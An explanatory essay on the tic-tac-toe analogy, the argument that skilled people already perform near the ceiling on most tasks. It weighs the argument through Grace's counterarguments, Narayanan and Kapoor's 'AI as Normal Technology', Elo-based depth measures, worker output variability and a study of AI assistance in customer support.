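# The tic-tac-toe analogy: do real-world tasks leave room for superhuman skill?

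## What the tic-tac-toe comparison claims

The tic-tac-toe analogy is an argument about the limits of superhuman intelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that outperforms the best people at most kinds of mental work. A careful player of tic-tac-toe never loses, however intelligent the opponent. Some sceptics suggest that many practical tasks are similar, in that skilled people already perform close to the best possible and a far more intelligent machine would have little to add. This matters in debates about AI risk because many accounts of how AI systems could overpower humanity depend on those systems doing important things much better than people do them now.

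### Why the game is finished

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, one with X and the other with O, and X moves first. The first player to fill a row, column or diagonal with their own marks wins. If the grid fills up without a completed line, the game is a draw. The game involves no chance or hidden information, so the moves alone decide the result.

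The game is also very small. In *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (2024), the programmer Chris Lomont counted 5,478 positions reachable in legal play, or 765 if rotated and reflected boards are treated as the same. The design firm Dubberly got the same counts and fitted all 765 boards on one poster.

Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a computer can find the result of every one by working backwards from the finished games. Lomont gives each finished game a score: +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won, and 0 for a draw. The program then scores the positions one move earlier. If it is X's turn, the position gets the highest score among those X can reach next, since X would choose that one, and if it is O's turn, it gets the lowest. Repeating this step back to the empty board gives it a score of 0, which means that tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. *Perfect play*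 is a way of playing that no opponent can improve on within the rules.

A single line of play shows how the draw comes about. Number the squares like this:

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

X opens in a corner, on 1. O must reply in the centre, on 5, because X can force a win after any other move. X takes the opposite corner, 9. O must avoid the two remaining corners, because if O took one, X would take the other and threaten two lines at once. O plays 2, which threatens the middle column, and every move after that is a forced block: X on 8, O on 7, X on 3, O on 6, X on 4. The grid is full and neither player has a line, so the game is a draw, and even a genius playing X can't do better against a child who knows the replies.

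The child also doesn't need to search through thousands of positions. The game researcher Jesper Juul, in *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, lists the sort of rules people pick up: the middle is a good start, a corner is the answer to an opening in the middle, and threatening two squares at once is a good way to win. A machine needs little more than this. Lomont built a program that never loses, whether it moves first or second, using a table of 96 positions with a stored move for each. *MENACE* (mscroggs, 2015) describes a machine that Donald Michie built out of 304 matchboxes in 1961, which learned to play better.

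Lomont also ran series of 100,000 games between a perfect player and one that chose legal moves at random.

| Moves first | Moves second | First player wins | Second player wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Random | 96,844 | 0 | 3,156 |
| Random | Perfect | 0 | 77,579 | 22,421 |
| Perfect | Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

The bottom row shows why tic-tac-toe is useless as a test of skill between careful players. But the game can still separate unbeatable players when their opponent is weak. Neither the program with the 96-entry table nor the program that used the full search ever lost, yet when they moved second against the random player, the table program won 85,070 games and the full-search program won 77,579. Unbeatable players can still differ in how often they profit from a weak opponent's mistakes, even though they can't do any better against an opponent who makes none.

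### Ceilings, headroom and the share already taken

The *skill ceiling* of a task is the best result that any player or worker could reach under its rules. *Headroom* is the distance between that ceiling and what skilled people achieve with ordinary tools. A task with little or no headroom is *saturated*. A task is *closed* if its permitted actions and measure of success are fixed in advance. Tic-tac-toe is closed and saturated. Chess is also closed and has a skill ceiling, but nobody has worked backwards through all of its positions. Running a company is not closed, because the owner may enter a different market, buy a competitor or change what counts as doing well.

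A simple fraction expresses how much of the possible gain from skill people have already taken:

r = (human score − unskilled score) / (ceiling − unskilled score)

The value of r is 0 when skilled people do no better than someone with no skill, and 1 when the task is saturated. For example, the task might be to play second against a perfect opponent, scored by the percentage of games drawn. The ceiling is 100, since a perfect opponent never loses. The unskilled score is about 3.2, the percentage of games the random player drew in Lomont's trials. A careful adult draws every game, so r = 1. For a child who draws 80 games in 100, r = (80 − 3.2) / (100 − 3.2), or about 0.79.

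Subtracting the unskilled score makes a real difference to r. When the random player moved first, it drew about 22.4% of games by luck alone. A child who draws 80 games in 100 when moving first therefore has an r of only about 0.74, because luck accounts for more of that score than it would if the child moved second.

Suppose a text contains 50 errors. An untrained reader finds 20, and a good proofreader with a dictionary and a spellchecker finds 47. Then r = (47 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.9 and the headroom is three errors, so no reader, however intelligent, can find more than three errors that the proofreader missed. Sceptics have this situation in mind when they compare ordinary work with tic-tac-toe.

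A ceiling on quality does not cap speed or cost. A program that finds all 50 errors finds only three more than the proofreader, but it may check ten thousand texts in the same time, for less than the proofreader's hourly wage. If the editor starts to count corrected texts per day, the old ceiling no longer applies. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, treats speed as a separate source of room for improvement, since on some tasks thinking time sets the pace and working twice as fast is worth twice as much. A claim that a task is saturated therefore needs to specify the measure.

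### The argument in three premises

The comparison is usually made in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Each practical task has a skill ceiling.
2. On most tasks that matter, skilled people with tools are already near that ceiling.
3. What an agent can achieve in the world is little more than its performance on such tasks.

So superhuman intelligence would add little.

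Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, at least for closed tasks. Nobody can correct 51 errors in a text that has only 50, and a finite game has a best achievable result whether or not anyone can compute it. But this premise alone does little to support the sceptic's case, because the ceiling may be far above anything people have reached.

The argument depends most on evidence for premise 2, the claim that skilled people are already near the top. A sceptic can support it by pointing out that most occupations are old, that their members have had strong incentives to copy whatever works, and that they use tools. Grace makes the last point when she calls human-level capability "a moving target", since the fair comparison is with people who have up-to-date tools, including AI tools. Her example is an AI system that makes art on its own initiative. It would be much faster than an artist of 2015,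 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If people's tools keep pace with independent AI systems, the advantage of those systems over people may stay small.

Using that point to defend premise 2 creates a problem if the tools can include a superhuman program. A proofreader with such a program would perform at the ceiling, but only because of the program's superhuman intelligence, so premise 2 would be true and the conclusion false. The definition of headroom therefore compares the ceiling with skilled people who have *ordinary* tools.

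Premise 2 also allows exceptions, since it covers only "most" important tasks. Suppose 95 important tasks out of 100 are saturated and the other five include designing new medicines or new weapons. Premise 2 is then true, but superhuman intelligence could still change a great deal. The conclusion follows only if the exceptions also matter little, which is much harder to establish than the number of saturated tasks.

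Premise 3 connects tasks to the world, and people who use the comparison leave it unstated more often than the other premises. It is unnecessary within tic-tac-toe, where there is nothing outside the game. In the real world, it rules out two possibilities. Modest improvements on many tasks could combine into a large one, or an agent could reach its goal by a route that makes the familiar tasks unnecessary. A sceptic who has shown only that individual tasks are saturated has not excluded either possibility.

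If all three premises hold, the world changes but remains recognisable. In Grace's sketch, better commercial decisions add some value to products that were already fulfilling much of their potential, and many of today's hard problems stay hard. AI systems could still be cheap, fast and widespread.

### Who raised the comparison, and who believes it

Most of the people who brought tic-tac-toe into this discussion did not believe that real-world tasks leave little room for superhuman skill. On 31 August 2022, Grace, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, published a list of counterarguments to the standard case that superhuman AI threatens human survival, noting where a step seems to be missing. In the entry on headroom, she writes that AI can vastly surpass people at a task only if there is ample room above human level, and that some tasks have none, with tic-tac-toe as "a classic example".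 She then sorts tasks by how much room they appear to leave. But she introduces the whole list as gaps that others may be able to fill, including some that she may herself think can be filled. On the overall amount of headroom, she writes, "My guess is a lot, but it isn't obvious."

A user of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, gave a more elaborate version. The user asked how anyone knows that people have not already come close to exhausting the gains from intelligence. Perhaps intelligence is like the opposable thumb, which gave humans a great advantage over chimpanzees, although a robot with a thousand perfectly dexterous hands would not threaten the species. The user then imagined a universe consisting of a white room and a huge pile of children's building blocks. A mouse can do nothing of note there, a chimpanzee can throw the blocks and stack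 a few, and a human can build towers, walls and perhaps a crude house. The user found it hard to see what more a superintelligent robot could do, and suggested that maybe an AI system could not outmanoeuvre humanity in real life for the same reason that it could not at tic-tac-toe.

The block universe illustrates a skill ceiling clearly, but it builds in premise 3. The blocks are the only material and the room is the entire world, which leaves no source for an unexpected method. Even so, the user allowed that a human with enough time might learn to sharpen the blocks or light a fire, neither of which is obvious from looking at a pile of toys. A ceiling is hard to judge by eye even in a world invented to have a low one. The user also raised the suspicion as a question, and granted that superintelligent AI could be very dangerous or very useful even if the suspicion were right.

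Some respondents attacked premise 2 on the grounds that humans have limited working memory and think slowly. One argued that a thousand copies of a mind no better than the mathematician John von Neumann's, each running a hundred thousand times faster, would be formidable even if no single thought were beyond a human.

The best-known form of the remark about unbeatable opponents comes from a dispute about chess. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal described playing Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human, after removing its queen. titotal, a modest club-level player, won nine games out of ten and concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat a large advantage in intelligence. This scepticism differs from the tic-tac-toe comparison because it concerns how much material the cleverer side has, and it is compatible with any amount of room for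 superhuman skill.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread on titotal's post replied that anyone can draw against any AI at tic-tac-toe, even AIXI, "provided the game actually stays confined to the actions on the board". AIXI is a theoretical ideal that no real computer could run. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes it as an agent that takes every computable environment into account, and lists as a known result that it scores the maximum on a formal measure of intelligence. The commenter still thought that real life leaves much more room for superhuman skill than tic-tac-toe does. They argued that tic-tac-toe saturates early because it has so few states and actions, whereas human level in the "game" of real life is more like a four-year-old playing a third game of chess.

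In the chess experiment, much of what had looked like a limit set by the missing queen later turned out to be a limit of Stockfish. Stockfish chooses its moves as though its opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to play when a queen down against an amateur. Other commenters in the same thread pointed to LeelaQueenOdds, a program trained for exactly that handicap. They quoted a March 2025 estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that a player would need a fast-game rating of about 2,550 on the website Lichess to break even against such a program. titotal's fast-game rating on that site was 1,200, though the conditions differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

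Another commenter in that thread came closest of all these participants to believing premise 2, arguing that people act under so much uncertainty that greater intelligence may help only on average over a very long time. The commenter gave the example of a single attempt to predict the weather a year ahead, in which a much cleverer forecaster would struggle to do better than anyone else.

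## Why some tasks leave little room above human skill

Premise 2 of the argument is that skilled people with tools are already near the ceiling on most important tasks. For tic-tac-toe, a computer can show this by working through every position. Nobody can do that for nursing or road haulage, so a sceptic needs another reason to think people are close to the best possible performance. Grace describes three situations in which little room for improvement seems to remain: people may already match the best known performance, they may already get most of the value a task can provide, or further progress may quickly become too hard for anyone.

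### Tasks with little left to gain

A Rubik's cube can't be more than solved, and someone who has learned a standard method solves it practically every time, so a machine can't be much more reliable. Grace puts extracting energy from fuel in the same group. A litre of heating oil contains a fixed amount of chemical energy, and a boiler can't turn more than that into heat. Plenty of paid work is like this. A payroll clerk who pays everyone the right amount on the right day has done the job as well as anyone could, and so has a courier who brings every parcel to the right door undamaged.

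Human skill at solving a Rubik's Cube leaves little room for improvement only if we measure reliability. A machine can still solve it in far fewer turns, because no position needs more than 20 and people who use memorised methods usually take many more.

Grace uses the fork as an example of a product that already delivers most of its possible value. A fork is useful mostly because it has a handle with prongs on the end, and people worked that out long ago. For illustration, she supposes that forks are "already 95% as good as they can be". If so, a perfect fork would be worth only about 5% more than a present one. Grace allows that a machine might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers do, but it couldn't make each fork twice as valuable.

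Performance can keep improving after the improvement stops being useful. A kitchen scale accurate to one gram is good enough for weighing flour, and one accurate to a thousandth of a gram won't make the bread taste better. In a pharmacy, though, the more accurate scale could prevent a dangerous dose. Similarly, a sceptic who shows that a brilliant designer could do little to improve forks hasn't shown that nobody can be a much better designer than people are now. The same designer might greatly improve surgical instruments.

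Some tasks leave little room because they are too hard rather than too easy. Grace mentions problems where computational limits restrict how well any method can perform across all cases. Route planning illustrates this. A van that has to visit 20 towns and return to its starting point has about 61 quadrillion possible round trips. Adding a 21st town multiplies that number by 20, and adding a 22nd multiplies it by another 21. A computer a thousand times faster could check every route for 22 towns, but not 23, in the time the slower one needs for 20. Cleverer methods quickly find very good routes among far more towns, but no known method quickly finds the shortest route in every case.

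Weather forecasting is limited instead by chaos, because small differences in the atmosphere today grow into large ones later. Suppose, for simplicity, that any error in the starting measurements doubles every day. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, and measurements a million times more precise by about twenty. Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. In her sketch of a world with little room for superhuman skill, planning has a similar limit, and plans can become only slightly more complicated before uncertainty makes them unworkable.

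Intractability is the most useful of the three for a sceptic, because it applies to difficult tasks, where one would otherwise expect intelligence to help most. But it shows only that progress must slow at some point, and people may still be far from it. A delivery firm that plans its routes by hand could be wasting a lot of fuel even though no computer can guarantee the shortest route for every set of addresses. Grace doesn't estimate how many important tasks belong to any of her groups.

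### Why chess may be misleading

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally, without using the tic-tac-toe comparison, that people are near the limit in many areas. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that its largest economic effects will take decades. They accept that AI capabilities are "likely to increase indefinitely", but they expect that in many areas more capable AI will still not get much better results than people do.

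Chess is the standard example of a task in which machines far outperform people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it gives the wrong impression. Chess rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at, but they argue that most work requires neither rapid calculation nor quick reactions. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect few real-world mental tasks in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. In many other areas, they think chance causes most of the remaining error and people are already close to the limit. They name two such areas, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, and researchers have since tested AI systems on both.

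But people have weaknesses besides slowness. Grace points out that they can hold only a few digits in their heads, and that they often think about one subject with mental habits suited to another. For example, she seems to rely on her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics. If experts commonly think like this, an AI system could outperform them even without time pressure.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that "most tasks aren't like chess". He sorted the limits on human ability into three kinds, with an example of each: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and knowledge limits (medical research). The slide doesn't explain the examples, but the likely reasoning is fairly clear. In chess, people lack computing power, which a machine can supply. In writing, the limit is in the task itself, perhaps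 because readers can enjoy or understand a text only so much. In medical research, people lack facts that they can get only from experiments.

Of these three kinds of limit, only an intrinsic one makes a task saturated. Medical research is far from its ceiling, since many diseases still have no cure. Progress is difficult because thinking harder does not replace a clinical trial, but an AI system that chose better drugs to test could get more cures from the same number of trials. Narayanan may be right that most tasks aren't like chess, but that alone doesn't mean people are near the ceiling on them.

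### How irreducible error works

*Irreducible error* is the error that remains after the best possible use of the available information, because the outcome is partly random. A guessing game shows how it limits skill. A machine draws coloured balls, and 70% of them are red. Before each draw, a player states a probability that the ball will be red. The player's error is the squared difference between that probability and the result, where red counts as 1 and any other colour as 0. If the true probability of red is p and the player always says q, the average error is

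p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The player can change only the second term. A player who says 0.6 has an average error of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Saying 0.7 lowers it to 0.21, the minimum for any player, however intelligent. The player who says 0.6 therefore has only 0.01 of headroom, even though their average error is 0.22.

The general form of the argument from irreducible error is that people's forecasts may be wrong very often even if a better forecaster could correct little of the error. This is a good reply to anyone who cites experts' mistakes as proof that AI could do far better.

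It is hard to know how much of the error is irreducible. Suppose the machine has two drums and uses each for half of the draws. Balls from one drum are red 90% of the time and balls from the other 50% of the time, and a small lamp shows which drum is in use. A player who hasn't noticed the lamp still says 0.7, still has an average error of 0.21, and may well believe that nobody could do better. A player who has noticed it says 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the drum, and has an average error of 0.17. The irreducible error was 0.17 for both players, but the first couldn't have learned this from the scores.

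Real experts are in the same position as the player who hasn't seen the lamp. When an election forecaster gets a result wrong, the miss looks the same whether it came from bad luck or from overlooking a clue that every other forecaster also missed. So Narayanan and Kapoor can't show that people are near the limit just by pointing out that an area is full of chance. They also leave some doubt about what "near" means. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say it's unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as limited patience or poor *calibration*, a mismatch between how confident people are and how often they are right.

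### Comparing AI with people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to doubt that AI will surpass people. In the same essay, they say that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools have given them the power to change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so improving AI also improves what people can do.

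For some purposes, the right comparison is between an AI system and people who also have AI. If an AI system tried to break into a bank's computers, the bank's staff would have AI systems of their own. The attacker's advantage over those defenders would matter more than its advantage over someone working without a computer.

Grace gives a reason why an AI system working alone might do much better than a person with AI tools on quick tasks but only slightly better on long, important ones. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic uses it more often than someone who has to fetch a calculator, and may buy cheaper groceries as a result. But when each makes one big financial decision, fetching the calculator takes almost no time by comparison, so the first person has no real advantage. Grace also gives two reasons why the gap could remain. Some abilities may not be available as tools, and a system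 that runs a whole project can fit each step to the final goal, which separate tools can't do.

But comparing AI with people who use AI can't measure headroom, because the human baseline should include only ordinary tools, and a superhuman program isn't an ordinary tool for a proofreader. The invented numbers below show how much this comparison can understate headroom.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
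|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Task B | 88 | 90 | 90 |

AI alone does no better than the person with AI on either task. It scores 50 points more than the unaided person on task A, more than double that person's score, but only two points more on task B. A reader who compares only the last two columns would miss the 50-point lead on task A.

Chess is like task A. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person in a team with a chess program "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI", and a person who defers to the program plays as well as it does. AI therefore has no advantage over people who use AI, even at chess, which is their own example of a game in which machines dramatically outperform humans. This means that comparing AI with people who use it can't show that any other task is saturated.

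Their specific prediction about forecasting and persuasion does not have this problem. They compare AI with trained people, particularly teams, who have at most "simple automated tools", which are close to the *ordinary tools* in the definition of headroom. An AI system could beat people with such tools, so evidence can show the prediction to be false.

Keeping a person in the team also takes time and money. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a human has to approve every AI decision, most of the benefit of automation disappears. The human then becomes a rubber stamp, or a less careful competitor wins. They therefore favour other forms of control, such as audits and monitoring. These may be good ways to keep people in charge, but a person who only supervises doesn't improve the work itself. People could keep control of AI systems that are far better than they are at a task, and such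 a task would have a lot of room above human skill.

### Why would the limit be at human level?

The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to the essay in 2025. Its members agree that irreducible error exists and that in some areas it eventually stops all improvement, but they see "no reason to place this at the human level".

They argue first that there is no single human level. The best performer in a village of 100 people is usually worse than the best in a city of a million, who is worse than the best in the world. As the population grows, more extraordinary people appear and surpass the supposed limit. Better methods and tools then raise performance further. The group thinks that someone looking for the limit of forecasting would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records)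 in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. They compare assuming that the current leader can't be beaten to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

They also argue from evolution. Human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where survival did not depend on making the most accurate forecasts possible, so it would be surprising if our brains were exactly good enough to reach the limit of forecasting accuracy.

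These are good reasons not to assume that people have reached a ceiling, but they don't show that the ceiling is higher. People can keep breaking records even when there is little room left to improve. Suppose that the best proofreaders of successive generations find 40, 45, 48 and then 49 of the 50 errors in a text, leaving only one to find. The same records could come from a task with a ceiling of 5,000. The shrinking gains are a better clue that the ceiling is near, although they may only mean that people have got as much as they can out of one method.

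Evolution didn't select for skill at tic-tac-toe or the Rubik's cube, but people reached the ceiling in both by practising, sharing what worked and stopping when nothing was left to improve. Human performance matching a low ceiling is therefore no coincidence, because people who keep improving will eventually hit any limit within their reach. It would be much more surprising for human performance to match the ceiling in a task where people are still getting better.

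The comparison with the speed of light assumes a huge gap, since light travels about 27 million times faster than the runner. It doesn't help us estimate whether the best possible election forecast is 2% better than the present best or twice as good. The point about villages and cities is more useful because it suggests a test. In tic-tac-toe, the best player in a village draws against the best player in the world. If the best results in some occupation were likewise no better in a large country than in a small town, that would be evidence that skill had reached its ceiling. If they improved with population, at least the small town's best workers would be below the ceiling.

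Members of the AI Futures Project also concede that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement. They find it more plausible that people are near a theoretical maximum in forecasting than in generating energy.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They objected that they had never claimed that human biology sets the limit, and they agreed that a prehistoric human couldn't forecast an election. They also think that irreducible error can fall over time. Better polls make better forecasts possible, and so does training people to use the extra data, some of which might come from AI-assisted research. But they doubt that forecasting benefits from huge amounts of computation in the way chess does. They think that a trained team of experts with relatively simple tools can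 get almost all of the accuracy that the data allow.

This version of their claim is more careful and answers the point about the savanna, but it also makes the limit easier to move. In the guessing game, adding a second lamp lowers the irreducible error, and noticing a lamp that was already there brings a guesser's error closer to that minimum. An AI system might do both, by collecting new facts and by finding patterns in facts that everybody had. People could be at the limit for the information they currently use and still fall well short of what a better investigator would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that people can use AI to investigate too, which returns to the comparison between AI and people who use it.

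### Narayanan and Kapoor's later position

Their views on the economy do not depend much on premise 2. In the September 2025 guide, they say they expect slow effects, even if AI capabilities advance quickly, because people and institutions take time to adopt a technology. They do add that earlier technologies have already delivered much of the available productivity gain in the parts of work that AI is applied to, and that regulation and other outside constraints limit the rest.

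The safety argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay depends more on the claim that there is little room above human skill. The essay argues that AI is much easier to control if it won't be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, especially if superhuman persuasion never arrives. If the claim is wrong, that part of the argument becomes weaker, although the essay's proposals for audits and monitoring could still be useful.

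They also say their general view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy a strong form of artificial general intelligence within a decade. This comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors published in Asterisk. They expect such a system to need long contact with the real world rather than to emerge from a laboratory. The ten-year test applies to their whole framework, and a slower arrival wouldn't show that any particular task leaves little room above human skill.

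Narayanan's most recent statement on limits is in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the transcript of his July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said that chaos makes it practically impossible for even a superintelligence to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. He added that "a surprising number of tasks" resemble weather prediction, and that people are "pretty much already at those limits". In the remaining tasks, he thinks people are usually limited by their learning and tools rather than their biology.

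For those remaining tasks, he described a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can make sure they win, partly through policy that stops companies from handing decisions over to AI. But if people win because the law keeps AI systems from acting alone, their win won't show how well those systems could have performed.

The lecture also gives a more realistic example of limited value than the fork. Narayanan said that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and perfectly while everything else took as long as before, a project would still take two-thirds of the time, and a team could complete at most 1.5 times as many projects. Even an AI system vastly better than any human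 programmer couldn't exceed that limit without also saving time on the other two-thirds, which Narayanan doesn't think AI is doing yet.

He didn't list the tasks he considers similar to weather prediction, or say how he judged that people had reached their limits. Weather prediction shows why these omissions matter. No one can precisely forecast the weather for a day one year from now, and tomorrow's forecast is already good, so neither leaves much room for a better forecaster. Any substantial room must be somewhere in between, perhaps in forecasts for the week after next, and an example set a year ahead doesn't show how much room there is.

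## How to measure the room left in a task

We can calculate r, the share of the possible gain that skilled people have already achieved, only if we know the ceiling. For most work we don't, so we have to estimate the room left from indirect evidence. That evidence can come from the number of skill levels in a game, the differences between workers, the effects of AI assistance or the history of the best results.

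### Counting skill levels

In a two-player game, differences in skill show up in the results. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, turns those results into ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's average result should be

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap d | Expected score of the stronger player |
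|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 191 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

To count skill levels, we choose a fixed margin, such as an expected score of 0.75, and treat the corresponding gap of 191 Elo points as one level. The number of levels between a beginner and the best possible play measures how much room the game leaves for skill.

William Robertie, a world backgammon champion, published an early version of this idea in *Inside Backgammon* in 1980. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) recounts that he defined a game's "complexity number" as the number of steps in strength between the worst player and the best, where a step is a difference that lets the better player win 70 to 75% of the time. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) develops a more formal measure of the same kind.

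Chess has many steps. Stockfish, the program that titotal played without its queen, has 21 strength settings, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives approximate ratings of 1,320 for the weakest and at least 3,200 for the strongest. That range covers about ten steps, starting at the level of an intermediate amateur rather than a beginner. The best human players are rated about 2,850, so the strongest setting would be nearly two steps above them, or more. These figures are rough because a program's rating depends on its hardware, version and thinking time, and because programs' ratings now come mostly from games against each other.

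Lomont's trials allow the same calculation for tic-tac-toe. Against an opponent who chose moves at random, his perfect player averaged 0.984 when it moved first and 0.888 when it moved second, or 0.936 overall. By the Elo formula, that score means a gap of about 466 points, or only two and a half steps, between random and perfect play. A child who has learned to block has already closed part of that gap. Nobody can be a step above a careful player, because a step requires an average score of 0.75 and the most anyone can average against a careful player is 0.5.

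Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues (2017), in *Depth in Strategic Games*, treat depth as a game's capacity to keep rewarding more thought and study. They picture a ladder of strategies, each stronger than the one below but harder to find or carry out. Even a game with billions of positions could be shallow if one simple rule always won.

For chess, the ladder has no known top, so counting steps gives only a minimum for the room above human players. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) describes programs that learned two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago, for which computers can work out perfect play. Each time the size of a program's neural network was multiplied by the same factor, its rating rose by about the same amount, until play was close to perfect and the curve flattened. If ratings in another game are still climbing steadily as programs grow, the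 ceiling is probably some way off. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the training method may have stopped working before play was close to perfect.

The number of steps also depends on how long each contest is. If one backgammon player wins 60% of single games against another, the gap between them is about 70 points, or a third of a step. If they play 21-game matches instead, the better player wins about 83% of the matches and the gap is nearly one and a half steps, although neither player has improved. The number of steps depends on who is competing too, since a tournament for beginners contains fewer levels than an open one. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition* therefore uses the phrase "depth of competition" rather than "complexity number".

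*Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (2019) suggests testing the same set of games with many different programs and several measures of depth, and trusting the results more where the measures broadly agree.

Counting steps works for games and other work that people can compare in pairs. For example, readers could choose between two translations of the same page, and their choices could be used to calculate Elo ratings for the translators. But readers who don't know the original language may miss serious errors, so two translators of very different accuracy could get the same rating. The ratings also don't show how much a step is worth. A three-step improvement in translation might make a contract hold up in court, or it might only make a menu slightly nicer to read.

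### Differences between workers

Employers can often count what workers produce, even though most jobs aren't head-to-head contests. Large differences in output between workers show that a job leaves room for skill. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, studied how these differences change as jobs become more demanding. They used the standard deviation of output, a typical distance between a worker and the average, as a percentage of average output. They corrected for measurement errors, which make workers look more different than they are, and for selection, which makes the remaining workers look more alike because employers turn away or dismiss many weak ones.

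The spread was about 19% in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998) matches these figures to unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, skilled jobs, and managerial and professional jobs. Sales jobs were not part of this progression and had a considerably larger spread.

If the average worker produces 100 units, a worker one standard deviation above average produces 119 in a simple job and 148 in a complex one. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one worker in six does at least that well. Estimates further above average are less reliable. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 48% would have about 2% of workers producing less than nothing, so it can't describe complex jobs exactly. In 2012, O'Boyle and Aguinis argued that job performance is heavily skewed rather than bell-shaped.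 Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013), in *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality*, replied that the most extreme skews may come from the measures used. They think a measure should cover the full range of workers and performance, among other conditions. A count of prizes doesn't cover the full range of performance because nearly everyone scores zero.

The spread in workers' results shows only how far most of them are below the best one, so a wide spread isn't evidence of room for superhuman skill. If four proofreaders find 20, 30, 40 and 50 of the 50 errors in a text, the spread is wide, but nobody can beat the last reader. A narrow spread can also leave a lot of room. Four chemists might each test hundreds of compounds for a new drug and find one or two promising candidates, while there may be thousands of better compounds that none of them has tried.

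The figures from Hunter and colleagues still count against one version of premise 2. If "skilled people" means ordinary competent professionals, they are clearly not near the ceiling in complex jobs, because some of their coworkers produce 50% more. An AI system that only matched those coworkers, but did so in every office and at every hour, would add a lot. A sceptic can avoid this problem by comparing AI with the best workers instead, but then needs evidence of how close those workers are to the ceiling, which the spread in output doesn't provide.

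Chess shows that a task can have a wide range of human skill and still leave plenty of room above the best players. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* reports Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. The programs then kept improving. The essay also suggests that the worst human players may play about as badly as anyone could, which would help explain why the human range is so wide.

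### Who improves with AI help

Giving workers an AI assistant provides more direct evidence, because it changes how well they can do the job. If beginners improve a lot and experts hardly at all, the experts may have had little room left to improve.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found this pattern among 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American business-software company. The agents, most of whom worked from the Philippines, answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat. The company gradually gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

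Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked the agents by their earlier speed, success at resolving issues and customer satisfaction. The weakest fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour. The strongest fifth had no increase, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

The strongest agents may have gained little from the assistant because they were already close to the best possible performance in support chat. Or they may have had little to learn from the assistant. Its makers had flagged conversations by the company's top performers and trained it on them, so a top agent was often getting advice based on the work of people like herself. She could have learned very little from that advice even if she had a lot of room to improve.

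The study doesn't settle which of these explanations is right, but some of its other results suggest that the job had room left. Before the company introduced the assistant, agents resolved 82% of their chats, though some of the remaining problems may have been impossible for any agent to fix. Agents who had the assistant from their first day were resolving more than three issues an hour after five months, while those who never had it reached only about 2.5 after eight to ten months. This shows that ordinary experienced agents had room to improve. It is weaker evidence about the very best agents, and the company didn't assign the two groups at random.

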